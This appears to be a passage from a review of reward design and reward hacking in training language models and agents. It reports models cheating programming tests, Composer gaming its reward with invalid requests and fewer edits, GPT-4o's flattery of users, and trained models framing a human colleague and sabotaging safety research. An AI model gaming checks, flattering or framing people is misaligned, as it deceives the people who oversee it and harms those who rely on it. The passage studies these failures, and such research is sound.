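
The classic study of what goes wrong during training is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When they optimised a language model's answers for a smaller model's score, that score kept rising. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gain in the gold score followed the formula

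gain = d × (α − βd)

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original language model's usual answers, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the gain peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and is back to zero when d is 10. Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline.

Later work with real training runs found that reward models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how easily a policy exploits them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models of different sizes. With a 7-billion-weight reward model, the policy earned higher rewards mainly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-weight model, answer length stayed much more stable, and the policy did best on a test of chat quality and about 3 per cent better in competition mathematics. A higher RewardBench score did not always lead to better chat quality.

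Lai and colleagues found an even clearer contrast between two reward models that explain their reasoning before choosing an answer. One chose correctly on 88.5 per cent of RewardBench 2 pairs and the other on 87.9 per cent. They used each to train the same language model with the same settings. The rewards rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained with the slightly less accurate reward model kept improving while the other policy's performance collapsed.

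Faulty reasoning in the reward model's written explanations may help explain the collapse. In one of the researchers' examples, a reward model correctly prefers a sympathetic reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but gives the reply's bullet points as the reason. A policy trained on that judgement may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. The reward model behind the collapse gave faulty reasons for 36.7 per cent of its correct judgements on RewardBench 2, compared with 20.1 per cent for the other reward model.

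Two reward models are too few to support a general conclusion, and a model's explanation may not reflect what determined its choice. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations and judged whether the reward models' explanations matched them, although the researchers checked its judgements against people's. Still, when the researchers trained reward models to give the right reason as well as the right choice, the policies trained with those reward models improved.

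#### Errors that help

Accuracy treats every wrong ranking as equally bad. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved that some errors do almost no harm and others speed up learning. In the simplest version of their model, training raises or lowers each answer's score in the policy at the rate

change = probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

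Suppose a language model gives a bad answer 69 per cent of the time, a mediocre one 30 per cent and an excellent one 1 per cent, with true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.16. Training raises the mediocre answer's score at a rate of 0.30 × 0.34 = 0.102 and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 0.84 = 0.0084. The mediocre answer's score rises about 12 times as fast, and the policy may settle on that answer for a long time.

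Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0. The average reward drops to 0.01, so the mediocre answer slowly becomes less likely and only the excellent one becomes more likely. A benchmark would count this as an error, but it helps the policy find the best answer. By contrast, an error about an answer that the policy almost never gives has little effect.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design measures of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These measures usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. The same reasoning applies to hand-coded rewards. Partial credit for a program that passes some of its tests can slow learning if the language model already writes partly correct programs much more often than fully correct ones.

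### Scoring the agent or scoring the reward

Training an agent tests a reward function together with the learner that will use it. This takes a lot of compute, since BIRD's main comparisons took about 1,500 searches, most of which trained 40 agents each. It also relies on the task metric, which can be as faulty as any other hand-coded reward. Testing the reward function directly takes much less compute but does not test it with the learner.

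Predicting training results is a problem for reward functions written by language models as well as for neural reward models. BIRD measured how far such functions were from the environments' hand-written ones, using a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. On Meta-World, the distance was about 0.2 to 0.3, compared with 0.65 for random reward functions. The search did not bring the functions closer to the hand-written ones, even though the agents improved. The distance also had almost no correlation with the agents' performance.

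*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) tests reward code directly with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares how two reward functions rank the same runs of an agent. A language model wrote rewards for managing a pandemic, giving insulin and driving on a highway. When the model was given an extremely detailed description of the true reward, its code often agreed with the true reward no better than code written without any such description.

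In their alternative method, language models wrote only the features, such as the share of people in critical condition. An algorithm then learned the weights from preferences between imagined outcomes. The reward was a readable weighted sum, and it agreed with the true reward better than reward code written directly by language models did. The preferences came from the true reward function or from a language model, not from people.

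## Evidence from large-scale and deployed systems

Most of the experiments so far used games, simulated robots or benchmarks built for research. Evidence from larger systems is less controlled, because companies change many things between model versions and publish only part of what they know. Their accounts are still valuable because they describe faults that the developers' tests missed.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

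Driving is harder to score than lifting a cube because a good drive is safe, quick, legal and comfortable, and passengers and pedestrians may disagree about how much each matters. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* reviews reward functions from 19 publications and proposes eight checks for them, most of which don't require a trained agent. The publications describe research projects, not commercial cars.

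One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but of the nine reward functions for which the researchers could estimate both returns, seven gave the crash the higher return. One of the seven was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. Another, from the paper that introduced the driving simulator CARLA, gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane, but only 0.00002 for a collision that does the maximum damage. A car that crashes after 500 metres earns about 501 points, while a parked car earns 0.

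The remaining two reward functions rank the parked car above the crash, so the researchers calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked became the better choice. One of the two, for crossing an intersection, subtracts 0.01 for every 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side.

| Outcome | Calculation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway, after 2 seconds | 10 × −0.01 − 10 | −10.1 |
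| Stay parked until time runs out, after 20 seconds | 100 × −0.01 | −1 |
| Cross safely in 4 seconds | 20 × −0.01 + 1 | 0.8 |

Compared with staying parked, a safe crossing gains 1.8 points and a crash loses 9.1. Driving therefore scores higher than parking if the car makes more than about five safe crossings per crash (9.1 / 1.8 ≈ 5.1). With crossings of about 20 metres, driving would still score higher even with a crash every 110 metres. To require 10,000 safe crossings per crash, the designer would have to raise the penalty from 10 to about 18,000.

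The risk this reward function tolerates also depends on the time limit, so it cannot be worked out from the reward formula alone. For intersections with a blocked view, episodes could last 60 seconds instead of 20. Staying parked then loses 3 points, and driving scores better on average if the car makes at least about two safe crossings per crash.

Even the strictest of the nine reward functions would allow about 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as the researchers roughly estimated for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. These figures depend on assumed speeds and distances and leave out discounting, but the researchers expected other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions.

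A designer might justify a small collision penalty by arguing that a large one would teach an unskilled agent never to move. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* suggests keeping the correct penalty in the true reward function and softening it early in training with a separate, temporary shaping term. At least 13 of the 19 publications used shaping, such as a penalty for changing lanes, which would also discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian. The researchers examined eight of these 13 closely, and none separated the shaping from the true reward.

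All these functions are explicit, and most are sums of a few terms. As with the experts' rewards in Hungry Thirsty, their faults become visible only when someone adds up the rewards for a whole run. Designers who adjust the weights by trial and error, as these designers did, may never do that calculation.

Rewarding only the outcome avoids the dangers of shaping, but designers can also describe the outcome wrongly. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) drew on about 60 cases in which agents did what a task literally specified without achieving its purpose. In one, a robot had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face after the robot let go. The robot turned the red block upside down, which raises the bottom face as high as stacking does if the blocks are equally tall. A correct description would also have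 to require the red block to be upright and on top of the blue one.

### Rewards that check an answer

In mathematics and programming, a short program can often check the outcome. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied on such checks to train the reasoning models that it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The first model, R1-Zero, learned from the sum of two hand-coded rewards:

reward = accuracy + format

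The accuracy reward relies on known answers in mathematics and on test cases in programming. The format reward requires the model to put its reasoning between two markers, but neither reward favors any particular way of reasoning.

The model writes 16 answers to each question. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 answers have the right format, and four are correct and get an accuracy reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The average accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that question.

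R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. DeepSeek did not use a neural reward model for these tasks because it had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates the process.

A reward that doesn't depend on the reasoning can also leave it hard to read. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same answer. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek added another hand-coded reward, equal to the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered performance.

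### How far the skills carried over

DeepSeek trained R1 in several stages and tested it after each one, which gives some evidence of how skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to other tasks. The first reinforcement-learning stage used program checks and the language reward. After further training on examples, the second reinforcement-learning stage added reward models for general requests.

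| Test | Before first stage | After first stage | Before second stage | After second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
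| Open-ended requests (ArenaHard) | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The first stage improved performance in mathematics, programming and science, but had little consistent effect on instruction following or open-ended requests. The pattern reversed in the second stage. Skills learned from checked answers therefore carried over to other reasoning problems, but much less to requests where quality is a matter of judgement.

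The large gains on open-ended requests probably overstate the reward models' contribution. The second stage also introduced new kinds of requests, so the reward was not the only change. One reward model also learned from 66,000 pairs of answers that another DeepSeek model had compared using the same prompt format as ArenaHard, one of the tests, so the reward resembled that test.

As precautions, DeepSeek had the judging model compare each of these pairs four times, with the answers in random order, and kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall. Even so, it used the reward models only for the last 400 of the second stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. This finding fits the overoptimisation seen in controlled experiments. DeepSeek considered large-scale reinforcement learning an open problem for tasks without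 a reliable check, such as writing.

### When a model exploits the check

A model can also pass a programming test without solving the problem. It might look up the expected outputs and print them, or make the program exit before the test checks anything. The rule "1 point if the tests pass" is easy to understand, but a reader can still overlook these possibilities because they depend on the software that runs the tests.

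*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail, cites a benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6 per cent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 per cent. The survey treats this as suggestive evidence that reinforcement learning encourages such behaviour. However, although both models started from the same base model, only V3 was trained to follow instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

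Reward-hacking rates from different companies are even harder to compare. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that reports of these rates state what counts as an exploit, whether the model could see the tests, how many independent runs there were, and whether the behaviour continued after developers closed the loophole. Without this information, a company's higher rate may only mean that its tests were easier to exploit.

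#### Wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that models which had learned to exploit such checks in its own coding environments also misbehaved in unrelated tests (summarised in Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*). According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), this included sabotaging safety research. The most reliable remedy Anthropic tested was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the checks is acceptable. The idea is that a model with permission to exploit a test does not learn to associate the exploit with bad behaviour in general.

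Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the finding with four openly available models. In one version, the prompt described three ways to cheat the tests but told the model not to use them. All four models learned to cheat under most training settings. Misbehaviour beyond cheating was much less consistent. In one test scenario, a model working as a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for breaking financial rules. One model did so in 27 per cent of attempts, but its average rate of misbehaviour across all tests was 6.4 per cent.

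In another version, the models learned about the exploits from some 70,000 artificial documents instead of the prompt. Two of the four models never learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. One run of a third model framed the colleague in 65 per cent of attempts. When Golechha and colleagues combined the documents with the prompt, the largest model misbehaved less after training than the comparison models. The spread of misbehaviour therefore depends on the model and the training set-up, as well as on whether the model cheats.

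Jose and Stastny obtained a clearer effect with another open model, Llama 3.3. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so correct solutions failed and cheating passed. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time, and they scored higher on a combined measure of misbehaviour than models that hadn't learned to cheat. With an inoculation prompt stating that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the models still cheated but otherwise scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Models trained with the loopholes closed also misbehaved less.

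Models trained with and without the inoculation prompt had the same reward function and earned points for the same cheating, yet they behaved differently in other situations. The wider effects of training therefore also depend on the text that accompanies the task, so even an interpretable reward function isn't enough to predict them.

Evidence on inoculation prompts is mixed. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from them in their own models. Jose and Stastny also tried to build in the permission beforehand by training the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults. Afterwards the model described reward hacking favourably, even under hostile questioning. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 per run for misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models without this preparation.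 A model's stated opinion of an exploit is therefore a poor predictor of how learning the exploit will affect it.

These were small experiments that invited cheating, so they can't show how often the problem occurs in commercial training. Anthropic's later experience suggests that reward hacking remains difficult to control. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that it had not found misbehaviour this severe in its audits before release, and that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. The company was working to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour.

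### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When a reward comes from human feedback, a policy can learn to satisfy the judges instead of doing the task. Krakovna and colleagues give an example from Christiano and colleagues' work on human preferences. A simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it looked to the judges as if it was holding the object.

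OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal generally useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believed the update as a whole had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

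A made-up example shows how changes to a reward can interact. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings make up 20 per cent of the reward, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each move 20 per cent of the total weight from the main signal to user ratings would therefore look harmless when tested separately but reverse the ranking when combined. OpenAI likewise reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, but it did not publish the weights.

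OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automatic tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some found the model's behaviour slightly off |
| Specific test for sycophancy | None existed in the release process |

The trial with users was a weak safeguard because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. An answer that pleases users will do well in the trial and on the reward. The expert testers' judgments did not depend on those ratings, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

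OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made the problem clear to the company. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. People often rate an answer before they know the results of following its advice, so the rating can't reflect those results. The explanation also listed planned remedies, including changes to core training techniques.

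The episode is good evidence that a signal from real users can contribute to a serious fault at scale, but weaker evidence of how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The same update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. To isolate the ratings' effect, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model without them and change nothing else, and it describes no such experiment in its account.

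### Learning from users while they work

The coding tool Cursor trains its language model, Composer, with a reward that depends on users' behaviour as well as their opinions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. The team releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it for regressions before releasing the next version. The reward comes from human feedback, but hand-written rules determine which responses count and by how much.

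Composer exploited two of those rules. The first rule discarded any example in which the model made an invalid request to another program, such as a malformed command to read a file. Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1, and the model has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding. A genuine attempt then earns −0.4 points on average, whereas an invalid request brings no penalty. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues stopped this by counting such requests as failures.

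The second rule tied part of the reward to the edits Composer made to a user's code. Composer could avoid a penalty for a bad edit by asking a question instead, and it began to edit less and less often. The developers noticed the decline and changed the reward. This fault would have been hard to find by reading a few conversations, because asking a question is often right.

In a trial with users of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 per cent and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. These improvements suggest the reward worked, though both measures may overlap with the signals used in training. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking easier to detect, because people who need working code complain when they don't get it. That argument is weaker for conversation, because users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the flattering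 model.

### A habit that outlasted its reward

A reward function can also affect models after developers stop using it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how the company's models came to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated conversations. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent.

The first clue came from ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 per cent of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the answers with those words. OpenAI does not state whether that reward was a hand-written rule or a learned model,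 but the test works for either.

OpenAI had applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. Some of the model's answers then became training examples for later models, which could spread the behavior further. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor even though it never offered the Nerdy personality.

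The habit was mostly harmless, but it shows that the retraining experiments would not reveal a fault that passes from one model to the next through training examples. The search also depended on knowing which words to look for, and a less conspicuous habit might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Why these systems could do without curiosity

None of these companies' accounts mentions a reward for novelty, surprise or learning progress. For example, DeepSeek's reward formula for the last stage of R1's training has terms for reasoning, general requests and language, but none for exploration.

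One likely reason is that a pretrained language model already finds some good answers by chance. Before reinforcement learning, R1-Zero solved 15.6 per cent of the AIME problems. A model with that chance of success on each independent attempt at a problem will get at least one of 16 attempts right 93 per cent of the time (1 − 0.844¹⁶), which gives the algorithm a success to reinforce. In the Atari game Venture, by contrast, agents needed an intrinsic bonus to score at all. An intrinsic reward could still be useful for problems that a language model almost never solves.

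These accounts therefore do not test intrinsic rewards in a commercial product, and the broadest evidence on curiosity described so far still comes from games. The absence of a curiosity failure on the scale of the GPT-4o episode is little evidence that such rewards are reliable, because none of these companies reports having used one in a product.
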